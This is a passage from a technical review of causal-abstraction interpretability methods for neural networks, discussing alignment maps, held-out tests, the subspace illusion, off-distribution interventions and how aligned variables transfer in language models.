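According to the appendix, the flexible map failed to generalise to new names only on the untrained model. The discussion in the main text omits this qualification, which makes it sound as if the map failed on the trained model too. The appendix result is much more favourable to held-out testing. A researcher who tested only familiar names would conclude that a random network implements the algorithm, but testing new names would lead them to conclude that only the trained network does, which is surely right.

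The hierarchical equality results suggest that testing on new content is not enough to catch a map that does the algorithm's work itself. The objects there are random lists of four numbers, so practically every object in the test swaps is new, yet a reversible map still scored over 80% on untrained networks. The map probably learned to compare objects. From a million examples, a small neural network can learn a general rule for whether two lists of numbers match and apply it to new lists from the same range. A map can't do the same with names in a model with random weights, because each name is an arbitrary vector, and learning to recognise a repeated "Mary" helps little with a name the map wasn't fitted to. A trained model already treats different names in much the same way, so a map fitted to some of them can rely on the model for the rest.

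If this is correct, a held-out test is demanding when the network can handle the new inputs and the map could not have learned to handle them by itself. Whether a split is strict enough therefore depends on the map as well as the data, and a split that is strict enough for a rotation may be too lenient for an eight-layer reversible network. The evidence for the names test is also limited, since it covers one task, one model size and one algorithm. The test distinguished a trained network from an untrained one. It is harder to distinguish a right algorithm from a wrong one on the same trained network, and testing on fresh swaps from the same generator did not do so in the And-Or and And-Or-And experiments.

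### An algorithm that resisted

One algorithm, the rival for hierarchical equality that carries the identity of x1 forward, scored badly under every map. Its IIA stayed around 50% in the trained network, even with the ten-layer reversible map. If the assumptions hold, a perfect map for this algorithm exists, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why their training had not found one.

They first checked whether the map could fit its own training data. Its training IIA never exceeded 55% on the full set of 1,280,000 swaps, but was over 99% on a set of 1,000. Neither score measures generalisation. The map had far too little capacity to memorise the full set, but enough to memorise the small one. A training score from a small build set is therefore almost worthless for a map this flexible, because it can be nearly perfect for an algorithm that scores at chance on a larger set.

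They also measured the distances between the network's states. Among the raw inputs, the closest pairs with the same values of B1 and B2 were about half as far apart as the closest pairs that differed in at least one of them (0.085 against 0.16). By the first layer the distances were 0.00057 and 0.011, a ratio of about 19, and by the third layer the ratio was about 45. Training had brought the states of inputs with the same B1 and B2 values close together. No two states coincided, so the identity of x1 was still encoded, but only in minute differences that the map would have had to detect and amplify.

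This case also helps explain a claim by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They write that the maps in the theorem are strikingly hard to find and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them, but they don't name an experiment. The description cannot apply to the algorithm with B1 and B2, or to the main Pythia experiments, because reversible maps learned near-perfect alignments in both. It also doesn't fit the untrained model with new names, because the theorem only guarantees that such maps exist for a network that solves the task. The best remaining matches are the identity of x1 and the one Pythia seed where the maps did not learn such an alignment. Such maps were therefore hard to learn for the identity of x1, but this difficulty is not a general defence against them. Even in that case, the map may only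 have been too small.

### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to go back to rotations. In the experiments above, they identified the right algorithm for both specially trained networks, and their scores on Pythia followed the model's ability. A more general argument for rotations is that if a variable lies along a fixed direction, later parts of the network can read it with a weighted sum, which is an operation they perform anyway. Geiger, Harding and Icard think explanations in terms a system itself uses are more likely to predict its behaviour on new inputs, and see this as a partial reason to focus on linear maps.

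The drawback is that some correct explanations will fail. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to memorise a sequence and repeat it. These networks read one token at a time and update a single state. The smallest ones, with 48 or 64 hidden units, encoded the token in a vector's direction and the position in its size, whereas the researchers had expected each position to have its own linear subspace. They call these representations onions because the positions are layered by magnitude and any single direction cuts through several layers.

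A simplified onion shows why a rotation cannot work here. Let tokens a and b have one coordinate each, and let the first, second and third positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "a b a" is then stored as (1.01, 0.10) and "b a b" as (0.10, 1.01), so the decimal digits show which token is where. Take "a b a" as the base and "b a b" as the source, and swap in the source's second token. The result should be "a a a", or (1.11, 0), which requires raising the base's first number by 0.1 and lowering its second by 0.1. But the source has a much lower first number than the base and a much higher second one. Under any rotation, copying coordinates from the source either leaves the base state unchanged or moves it closer to the source. It cannot produce the required state, which lies in the opposite direction.

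A non-linear map that reads individual digits would perform this swap. A researcher who allows only rotations would reject the explanation "the network stores the token at each position", even though it is true of this network.

It is unclear how much this matters for larger models. Networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 hidden units stored the tokens in separate linear subspaces, although Csordás and colleagues found these networks compatible with onion-based mechanisms too. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. They cite a report of a non-linear board representation in a model trained on games of Othello, but also later work that disputes it. Sutter and colleagues list a circular arrangement of the days of the week among non-linear encodings, while Geiger, Harding and Icard describe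 the features in the same research as linear but multi-dimensional. The second description is the relevant one for a rotation, because a two-dimensional subspace can hold a whole circle.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence. As Csordás and colleagues point out, causal analyses typically intervene only on linear representations, so they would miss an onion representation.

Even linear maps can fit without explaining, as the DAS results on very wide random networks showed. On Pythia, the linear map sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that the map may partly learn the task itself. A linear map can also succeed by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use.

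Researchers had a similar dispute over probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a variable from a network's internal state. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable on its own, and a weak one may miss information that is present. Researchers proposed control tasks, charts of accuracy against complexity, and penalties for the length of a probe's description, but never settled on one approach. For alignment maps, Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Researchers with reason to expect linear storage can restrict themselves to linear maps, but everyone else has to balance accuracy against complexity without a principled rule.

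Their Pythia results suggest reporting IIA for each map depth in the meantime. On the untrained 410 million parameter model, only the deeper reversible maps came close to a perfect IIA on familiar names, while one reversible layer was enough on the fully trained model. A single score from the eight-layer map would hide this difference. Testing on new names also separates the two models. This test requires keeping some names out of the map's training data, but it doesn't require any assumption about how the network stores its variables.

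## Interventions that create activations the network never produces

An interchange intervention can be out of distribution in two ways. The prompts may be unfamiliar, because they contain new names or follow a new template, or the edited internal state may be one that no input produces, even if the prompts are ordinary. Testing on held-out inputs addresses only the first problem. The second can affect any swap, in the build set or the held-out set, because a swap inserts part of the state from one input into the state from another, and the network may never produce that combination on its own.

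In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, swapping B1 gave the four neurons the values 2, 0, 0 and 1, which is also their state on the input (C, A, B, C). Under the mistaken alignment that assigns B1 to h1 alone, a swap with (A, B, C, C) as the base and (C, A, B, B) as the source gives 2, 1, 0 and 0. No input produces this state, since x1 can't be both larger and smaller than x2. The network computes a distance of 3 between objects that differ by at most 2 and answers False. The algorithm also answers False, so the swap counts as a success.

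### A swap in two dimensions

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses a simple example to show how easily an intervention can create activations the network never produces. Suppose a network's natural states for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Rotating the axes first, as DAS does, would not help, because rotating a disc about its centre leaves it unchanged.

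Grant and colleagues also prove that coordinate swaps always stay within a set of states only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others. Among convex sets, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

Researchers sometimes need to create an unnatural state, however. If two variables always change together in the data, a researcher can only find out whether the network stores them separately by creating a combination that never occurs in the data.

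### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how such a state can produce the right answer by the wrong route. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x and returns it, using three hidden neurons:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x  
y = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

Neuron h1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is called causally disconnected. Neuron h2 could change the output but is zero on every input, so it is called dormant. Neuron h3 carries the signal from the input to the output.

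The next swap uses the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which weights h1 and h2 equally, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source.

1. The base state is (1, 0, 1) and the source state is (5, 0, 5).
2. Along the chosen direction, the base is at 0.71 and the source at 3.54. The difference of 2.83 comes entirely from h1.
3. The swap moves the base state by 2.83 in that direction, which adds 2 to h1 and 2 to h2. The new state is (3, 2, 1).
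4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

| What the swap changes | Edited state | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h1 alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction combining h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Neither h1 nor h2 can change the answer alone, but together they do, because variation in h1 pushes h2 to a value it never normally has. The algebra holds for any two numbers, so this alignment has an IIA of 100% on every input distribution.

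Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Part of each layer is an MLP, which in this model computes 3,072 hidden activations and compresses them to 768 numbers before adding them to the stream. At least 2,304 independent directions in the space of hidden activations are therefore disconnected, meaning that changes along them have no effect on anything later.

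Makelov and colleagues studied one variable, the position of the repeated name. Kevin Wang and co-authors had found that components in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, that components in later layers read it, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. All their test swaps reversed the position, so each should have made the network output the repeated name. They measured how often it did, which is the IIA for these swaps. They also measured the percentage of the network's log-odds preference for the original answer that the swap removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reverses on average.

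| What the swap changes | Preference removed | IIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole hidden state of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the MLP's whole hidden state slightly strengthened the original answer, yet swapping one direction within it removed almost half the preference. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that later weights ignore. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without such a part. (For the residual stream, "disconnected" means ignored by the three main components that read the position, since no direction there is ignored by everything.)

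The MLP direction achieved the results in the table on held-out prompts, which had new names, objects and places and a new sentence template. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even larger effect when they gave a copy of the MLP random weights and added the change in the copy's output to the real layer's output. The effect therefore seems to depend more on the MLP's position in the network than on what it has learned.

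### The reply and the remaining dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that nothing prevents natural activations from varying along directions that later weights ignore, so even a correct representation will usually have a disconnected part.

One example is h3 in the toy network, which both sides consider the right direction. It is the sum of a part that the output weights map to zero, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping only the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. This is 20% of the full effect, so the test rejects h3.

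This result depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap using directions of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the result worse, but it improves the result. But the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than h3 does. Neither version of the test can identify the correct direction in this network, so the broader objection still holds.

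Wu and colleagues also argue that the experiments on real models are weak. They see an IIA of 4.2%, in a network that gets about 91% of the prompts right, as a failure to find anything. They consider the preference measure misleading, because a fall in the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components contribute to the answer. If three components each removed half the preference, the answer would change, although none could change it alone.

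A second experiment had much higher success rates. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome". Intervening along these directions often worked, while swapping the whole MLP state had a negligible effect. But they trained and tested each direction on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this can lead to overfitting, and that the corresponding high-level model just returns the source's answer.

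Neither experiment therefore shows an unused route in a language model producing a high IIA on held-out swaps. The name-position experiment used held-out prompts, but its IIA was low and rose to only 13% with 100 dimensions instead of one. In the experiment on facts, the swaps succeeded, but there were no held-out pairs. Both sides accept that a swap can work through an unused route, and in the toy network this gives a perfect score.

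They still disagree about what makes a route the wrong one. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that the swap might disturb only one of them. They consider this unlikely, partly because a similar direction should exist in almost any MLP between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it. They also show that rotating the toy network's axes makes the illusory direction the one that carries the input, so calling it illusory assumes that the individual neurons are the right units. They argue that it is reasonable to treat MLPs and attention heads (the components that move information between words) as separate units in a language model, because they do different jobs. *Parasite Features* (2026) treats the illusion as a special case of a wider problem, in which an alignment map exploits spurious geometric relationships.

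### Measuring the distance from natural states

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move a network's states. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to a state. The second passes the state through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds it from a few features. The third, Boundless DAS, is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to use for a variable. They tested the first two on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the third on a 7-billion-parameter model.

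The paper's main measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest possible average distance between partners when a set of edited states is matched with a set of natural states. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between two sets of natural states. The paper also reports other measures, including the distance from an edited state to the nearest natural state and to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states.

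In the toy network, the correct swap looks worse than the illusory one when measured by distance to the nearest natural state. The correct swap, of h3 alone, gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces because h1 and h3 are always equal. It is 2.83 from the nearest natural state, while the illusory swap's state, (3, 2, 1), is 2.45 away. The order reverses when distance is measured from (5, 0, 5), the natural state with the intended value. The correct swap is 4.0 from that state and the illusory one is 4.9. The intended state is the more useful comparison, but even the correct swap is far from it because h1 still has its old value.

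### Harmless and harmful divergence

That old value of h1 is what Grant and colleagues call a harmless divergence. They define the behavioural null-space as the changes that leave the output the same when added to any state in a chosen set. A divergence made up of such changes can't lead to a wrong conclusion about the output, but it can lead to one about a step between the edited layer and the output, so whether it is harmless depends on the claim being tested.

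The paper calls a divergence "pernicious", or harmful, if it activates a route that is inactive on natural inputs. Its example is a small network with three hidden units, which outputs class A whenever the units' total is positive. No natural input activates the third unit. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B state changes the answer to A, as intended, but for one of the two class B states, the third unit is then the only active one.

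They then extend the network so that its answer also depends on a number supplied by the context. When that number is below 0.75, both edited states give A. Between 0.75 and 1, the state that activates the third unit gives a new class, C, which no natural state produces in that range, while the other still gives A. Every edit tested below 0.75 would therefore succeed, but edits that rely on the third unit would fail between 0.75 and 1. An unused route can thus create a generalisation gap, which held-out contexts would reveal if they included numbers between 0.75 and 1.

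Their procedure for classifying a divergence has four steps:

1. Find the natural states closest to the edited state, among those of the class the edit was meant to produce.
2. Fit a flat surface through these neighbours, and take the part of the edited state that sticks out from it.
3. Add that part to many other natural states and run the rest of the network.
4. Call the divergence harmless if the output never changes by more than a set tolerance.

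Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can miss a context left out of step 3. They have no method that classifies divergences correctly for every kind of claim.

### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

The proposed remedy adds a penalty to DAS training. For each swap, it averages natural states in which the variables already have the values the swap should produce. The penalty grows with the edited state's distance from that average. With Boundless DAS on the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA.

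A modified penalty applies only to the dimensions assigned to each variable. On a synthetic task with ten classes, training on this penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007 and an IIA of 99.9% on held-out classes, compared with 0.032 and 99.7% for training on the network's answers. The penalty also did better in a harder test, which used one group of closely spaced classes and another of widely spaced ones, with alignments trained on one group and tested on the other.

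Across 30 training runs, each 0.1 increase in distance was associated with an IIA about 3.4 points lower on the unfamiliar classes, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA. This is the most direct evidence that unnatural states predict poor generalisation. However, it comes only from very small networks, and the runs mixed three training objectives, which might have affected distance and IIA separately.

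The penalty also needs natural examples of the intended combination. The Boundless DAS data contained few, so Grant and colleagues generated prompts to supply them. If no input has the combination, the penalty has no target. Once the penalty is part of training, a short distance on the training swaps is no longer independent evidence, because training optimizes for it, just as it does for a high IIA.

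A smaller distance does not guarantee that unused pathways stay inactive either. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) argues that the penalty reduces divergence in general without targeting the harmful part. The paper adds artificial pathways to a real model, and these have no effect on the benchmark prompts. The researchers therefore know which interventions are harmful and can score detection methods against the correct answer.

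Another approach chooses subspaces without optimising the effect of a swap. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that carry little information about one another, so their contents can be recombined more freely. In the toy network, this criterion favours the direction in which h1 and h3 change together. A swap along this direction produces the natural state (5, 0, 5).

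### What to report alongside IIA

New inputs alone would not expose the illusion in the toy network, and in GPT-2 small, the illusion persisted with new names and a new template. New inputs help only if they change something that the unused route responds to. Held-out tests therefore also need checks on the edited states.

The easiest check is to swap the whole component as well as the learned subspace and compare the effects. In GPT-2 small, this exposed the problem because the two effects had opposite signs. The check isn't conclusive, since real signals can cancel, and it misses the toy case. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the illusory swap there has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, which all information at a given word has to pass through. That makes the illusion less likely but can't rule it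 out, because the toy network's hidden layer is also a complete bottleneck.

A distance check should account for correlations between activations. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same length, and each coordinate is only one standard deviation from the mean, but the second combination is rare. The Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for correlations, is 1.0 for the first state and 4.5 for the second. Checking only the size of an edit would miss this difference. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a learned swap can activate an unused pathway while staying within the normal scale, because the edit is never larger than the difference between the source and base states.

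*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags edited states whose Mahalanobis distance is above 2 by default. That threshold suits one or two dimensions, but in 768 dimensions an ordinary natural state has a distance of about √768 ≈ 28, so the library would flag almost every state. A better threshold would be based on the distances of natural states not used to estimate the averages and correlations. The library also labels a flagged edit "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. A correct swap should also have a large effect, so the label is a reason to investigate an edit but doesn't prove that the edit is misleading.

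The most direct evidence comes from the layers after the edit. Makelov and colleagues measured the MLP's output along the direction that the later name-reading components respond to. This output barely differed between the two name positions without the swap, but differed strongly and with the opposite sign when the swap was made. Grant and colleagues similarly suggest looking for units that become active only after an edit. If a natural prompt has the variable values that the edit is meant to set, researchers can compare its later activations with those of the edited run.

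Researchers could also split the held-out IIA by distance, scoring swaps that stay within the natural range separately from the rest. A high score on the first group would be hard to attribute to unnatural states. If only the second group scored well, the explanation would depend on states the network never reaches by itself.

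## How far aligned variables transfer in language models

Several studies have learned where a language model stores a variable and then tested that alignment on different material. The reported drop in score ranges from none to almost total. Some studies report only the score on the new material, so the size of the drop is unknown.

### Price comparisons in Alpaca

If a layer's state has 4,096 dimensions, a researcher using ordinary DAS has thousands of options for how many to give each variable, at every layer and position. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with Boundless DAS, which learns the number together with the rotation. Each variable gets a start and an end boundary among the rotated dimensions, and dimension k has the weight

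w = σ((k − start) / β) × σ((end − k) / β),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A swap takes a share w of dimension k from the source and the rest from the base. With boundaries at 0 and 100 and β = 10, the 110th dimension has a weight of 0.27. Training moves the boundaries by gradient descent and gradually lowers β. At β = 1 the same weight is practically zero. For scoring, the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1.

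They applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned to follow instructions. The prompt gives a price bracket and an amount, and the model should answer "Yes" if the amount is inside the bracket and "No" otherwise. One candidate algorithm has two variables, one for whether the amount is above the lower bound and one for whether it is below the upper bound. For example, if the bracket is 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, a base amount of 0.50 and a source amount of 9.50 both give "No", the first because it is too low and the second because it is too high. Copying the lower-bound variable from the source to the base changes it from False to True. The base amount is still below the upper bound, so the algorithm now predicts "Yes".

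Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly. The best IIA was 90% for an algorithm whose only variable is the lower-bound check and 86% for the one with both checks. It was lower for two alternatives, at 72% for an algorithm that stores the bracket as a single item and 70% for one that compares the amount with the bracket's midpoint. Random rotations scored about 50% for the algorithms with checks and about 60% for the two alternatives, so the alternatives scored only about 10 to 12 points above random rotations.

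To test new prices, Wu and colleagues trained an alignment for the lower-bound check on a single bracket, 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, then froze it and tested it on a bracket of 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. An amount of 4.00 dollars, for example, fails the lower-bound check in the training bracket but passes it in the new one. IIA was 94% on the training bracket and 95% on the new one. These scores match the network's unedited accuracy on each bracket, so normalising them reveals no gap between the brackets.

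In separate tests of the alignment for both checks, they put irrelevant text, drawn from 20 passages, in front of the instruction and replaced the answers "Yes" and "No" with "True" and "False". IIA fell from 86% to 83% each time. (The paper's text gives these drops as 2% and 1%, which does not match its table.) With 1,000 pairs in each set, the interval around a 3-point gap would extend about 3.2 points either way. The network's own accuracy also fell by a point, so there is little evidence of a real loss.

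One reason for caution is that every figure is the highest IIA over all the layers and positions tested. The best site on the new material may not be the best site on the old, and choosing it by its score on the new material means the test is no longer fully held out. This probably matters most for the change to "True" and "False", where IIA dropped at the last position in the top layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network has already merged the variables with the answer words by that point. An alignment fixed at that site in advance would have transferred worse than the published maximum suggests.

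IIA depended more on whether the network was right, at 88% on inputs that Alpaca answers correctly and 71% on 1,000 inputs that it gets wrong. Scores varied similarly across layers and positions in both cases (a correlation of 0.84 with the main results), which the researchers take as a sign that the network uses the same mechanism and narrowly misses the answer. That is plausible, but with a floor near 50%, an IIA of 71% leaves much of the behaviour on those inputs unexplained.

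As a control, they ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights. IIA reached 69% at some positions, compared with 66% for always giving the most frequent answer. The alignment had mostly learned to make the model output either "yes" or "no", and the same method could make it output "dog" or "give" instead. The control's IIA fell to 0% on every robustness check. Like the test on new names that separated trained from untrained Pythia models, these checks showed that an alignment worked only by chance. But this control was easy to catch, because its IIA was barely above the most-frequent-answer baseline even on the build distribution.

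### RAVEL and its two demands

A swap meant to change one attribute of a city could also change others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for measuring both the intended and unintended changes. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude.

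Suppose an alignment claims to have found the continent. The base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is a sentence that mentions Tokyo. After the swap, the model should answer "Asia". With "People in Paris speak" as the base, the same swap should leave the answer "French" unchanged. The share of swaps that change the target attribute correctly is called Cause, and the share that leave the other attributes alone is called Iso, for isolation. The final score is their average:

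score = (Cause + Iso) / 2.

Two trivial strategies, copying the entire state (which tends to change everything) and making an edit with no effect, can each meet only one of the demands. Each scores around 50% at best, so results in the fifties are modest.

The dataset has two held-out tests. The entity split uses half the entities for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing, with the same prompt templates in all three groups. The context split divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same. Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama2-7B, editing the state at the last token of the entity's name. One of them, differential binary masking (DBM), learns which of the network's existing dimensions to swap, without rotating them first.

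| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DBM | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DBM trained on both demands | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained on both demands | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Ordinary DAS training rewards only the change in the target attribute. Multi-task DAS, in the last row, also penalises changes to other attributes. This added 8.3 points on new templates but only 3.6 on new entities, so some of the benefit of the extra training may be limited to the entities used in training.

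Calculating a generalisation gap from these scores would require a matching score on familiar entities and templates, and there is none. The 5.5-point difference between the last two figures is between two held-out tests, each with its own training set. The published scores are also the highest across layers on the test data, so the choice of layer depended on that data.

How well an alignment transfers to new entities depends heavily on the layer. For the country of a city, alignments in early layers had a low Cause score on unseen cities. From layer 8 onwards Cause was relatively high, and between layers 8 and 16 Iso rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Early layers probably represent mostly which name is present, so training an alignment there fits the country of each training city separately, which doesn't help with unseen cities. By the middle layers, the network has probably retrieved facts about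 the city and stored them in a form that different cities share.

Some attributes stayed entangled even with training on both demands. Swapping a city's country also tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude changed together. With ordinary DAS, swapping the continent changed the timezone 62% of the time, but multi-task DAS separated continent and timezone far better. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, which suggests that the cause is how the network stores the attributes. In such cases, a high-level model with two separate variables is wrong, and a better alignment would not fix it.

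### A benchmark with a hidden test set

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark covers the country, continent and language of cities, alongside indirect object identification, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. It has one track for circuits and one for aligned variables. Each prompt comes with a fixed set of altered prompts to use as sources, so all methods are scored on the same swaps.

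The designers chose these sources to separate variables that usually agree. For example, a base question might have options labelled A, B, C and D, with the fourth correct. In the source, the labels are E, Z, F and L, and the third option is correct. If a swap copies the position of the correct answer, the network should output the base's third label, C. If it copies the answer's letter, the network should output F. The unedited answer is D, so all three outcomes differ.

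Most tasks have a training set, a validation set for tuning, a public test set and a private one. The sizes vary widely. Indirect object identification has 10,000 training examples and 1,000 in each test set, while the simpler multiple-choice task has 110 training examples and 50 in each test set. For indirect object identification, even the public test set shares no templates or content words with the training set.

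Researchers enter the track for aligned variables by uploading code for an alignment map and its inverse, the trained map for each task and model, and functions that pick the token positions where the map applies. The organisers then run the swaps on the private data and average the results over layers, positions and types of source. This prevents entrants from choosing the best site after seeing the hidden scores.

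The rules require the map to be invertible but do not limit its complexity, and a hidden test set cannot fix this weakness. An entrant could improve on the benchmark's linear baselines with a map that does part of the task itself, as Sutter and colleagues' reversible networks probably did.

DAS usually ranked first among the baselines. For the position of the correct answer in the simpler multiple-choice task, its average IIA across layers in Gemma-2 2B was 77%. DBM reached 63% on the network's ordinary dimensions and 51% on sparse autoencoder features, and copying the whole state reached 44%. Across tasks, autoencoder features were generally no better than ordinary dimensions. For the answer itself, however, copying the whole state reached 100% in its best layer, compared with 97% for DAS. Copying the whole state is guaranteed to reach 100% at the end of the network, because the last token's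 state already determines the answer there. The average across layers is therefore more informative than the maximum here, although it includes layers where the variable may not exist.

The arithmetic task produced a clear failure of transfer between types of source. The variable is the carry in two-digit addition, which is 1 when the units digits add up to 10 or more. Here are two swaps with 27 + 64 as the base, using sources from the benchmark's own examples:

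| Source | Carry in the source | Predicted answer after swapping the carry | Answer if the swap copies the tens digit of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 + 60 = 81 | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| 42 + 29 = 71 | 1 | 91 | 71 |

The source 21 + 60 differs from the base only in its units digits, so the carry and the result's tens digit change together. Sources like this cannot distinguish the two variables, and on them both DAS and copying the whole state seemed to locate the carry in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues report that the carry alignment failed completely on randomly chosen sources, and they conclude that the state at that site probably holds the tens digit of the answer.

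They suggest that the carry might be represented non-linearly, and hope that more complex maps will find it. Because of the weakness in the rules, a high score from such a map would count as evidence of a carry only after a control on an untrained network.

In Gemma-2 2B, DAS found a city's country well when the source prompt asked about an attribute, but IIA was generally lower when the source was an ordinary Wikipedia sentence that mentions the city. Wikipedia sentences are a more demanding test because they don't lead the network to compute an answer that a swap could copy by accident.

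### Competing mechanisms for pronouns

The researchers above looked for one algorithm that a network uses throughout a task. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied a task in which several mechanisms seem to compete. A prompt might read: "The technician was tired because they had slept badly. The customer was cheerful because she had slept well. The technician said that ___ had finished the repair." The right pronoun is "they", because the text already used it for the technician. A network that repeats the most recent pronoun would choose "she", and one that relies on stereotypes about technicians might choose "he".

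The researchers used Boundless DAS to look for all three mechanisms, which they call group binding, recency and stereotype, in six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They built three datasets of 14,400 examples. In each one, two of the mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source, which isolates the third. They then froze one rotation per mechanism and scored it on all three datasets. The recency rotations show the largest differences:

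| Model | Dataset isolating recency | Dataset isolating group binding | Dataset isolating stereotype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 68% | 49% | 32% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 89% | 83% | 13% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 74% | 53% | 57% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 73% | 75% | 58% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 99% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 78% | 53% |

If the researchers trained these rotations on the dataset that isolates recency, the gap between that dataset and the one that isolates stereotype ranges from 15 points for OLMo-2 13B to 99 points for Gemma-2 9B. The training dataset is an inference, because they trained nine rotations per model, one for each mechanism and dataset, and do not state which three they froze.

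It is also unclear whether a low score counts against the alignment. Trinley and colleagues designed the comparison to check that the mechanisms occupy different subspaces, and they read the low scores as evidence that recency is separate from the other two. If so, a recency rotation should do badly on a dataset built to isolate stereotypes. Yet in a separate experiment, a recency alignment trained on that dataset reached 100% in Gemma-2 9B. If both experiments count the same answers as correct, the frozen rotation missed a recency signal that a newly trained rotation could find.

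The paper's examples also do not make clear what a successful recency swap transfers. The correct answer after a swap is the pronoun that recency predicts, and in these examples that is the customer's pronoun from the base, even where the source contains only a different one.

In the study's main result, a combination of the three mechanisms accounts for 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour in ten models. The researchers copied whole states between runs, without a learned rotation, and recorded the network's probabilities for "he", "she" and "they". They then fitted a formula with seven weights to those probabilities. The percentages measure the similarity between the fitted and actual distributions, not IIA, and can be high even when the most likely pronoun differs.

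Removing group binding from the formula raised the similarity for OLMo-2 13B from 0.953 to 0.975. The smaller formula is the larger one with the group-binding weight set to zero, so removing the term cannot improve the best possible fit to the same data. Either the fitting procedure did not find the best weights or the larger formula overfitted its training data. In both cases, the result is weak evidence about whether the network uses group binding.

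### The results by level

The table places these results on the scale of novelty from earlier in the report. It also includes Sutter and colleagues' test of a linear map on new names and Muratore and Mathis's tests on multiple-choice questions, both covered there. A dash means there is no comparable figure. The RAVEL entries are averages of Cause and Iso, and the other percentages are IIA.

| What is new | Study and model | Variable | Build score | Held-out score | Gap |
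| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs or questions of the same kind | Mueller and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B | Position of the correct answer | — | 77% on average, 93% in the best layer | — |
| Prices | Wu and colleagues, Alpaca 7B | Lower-bound check | 94% | 95% | −1 point |
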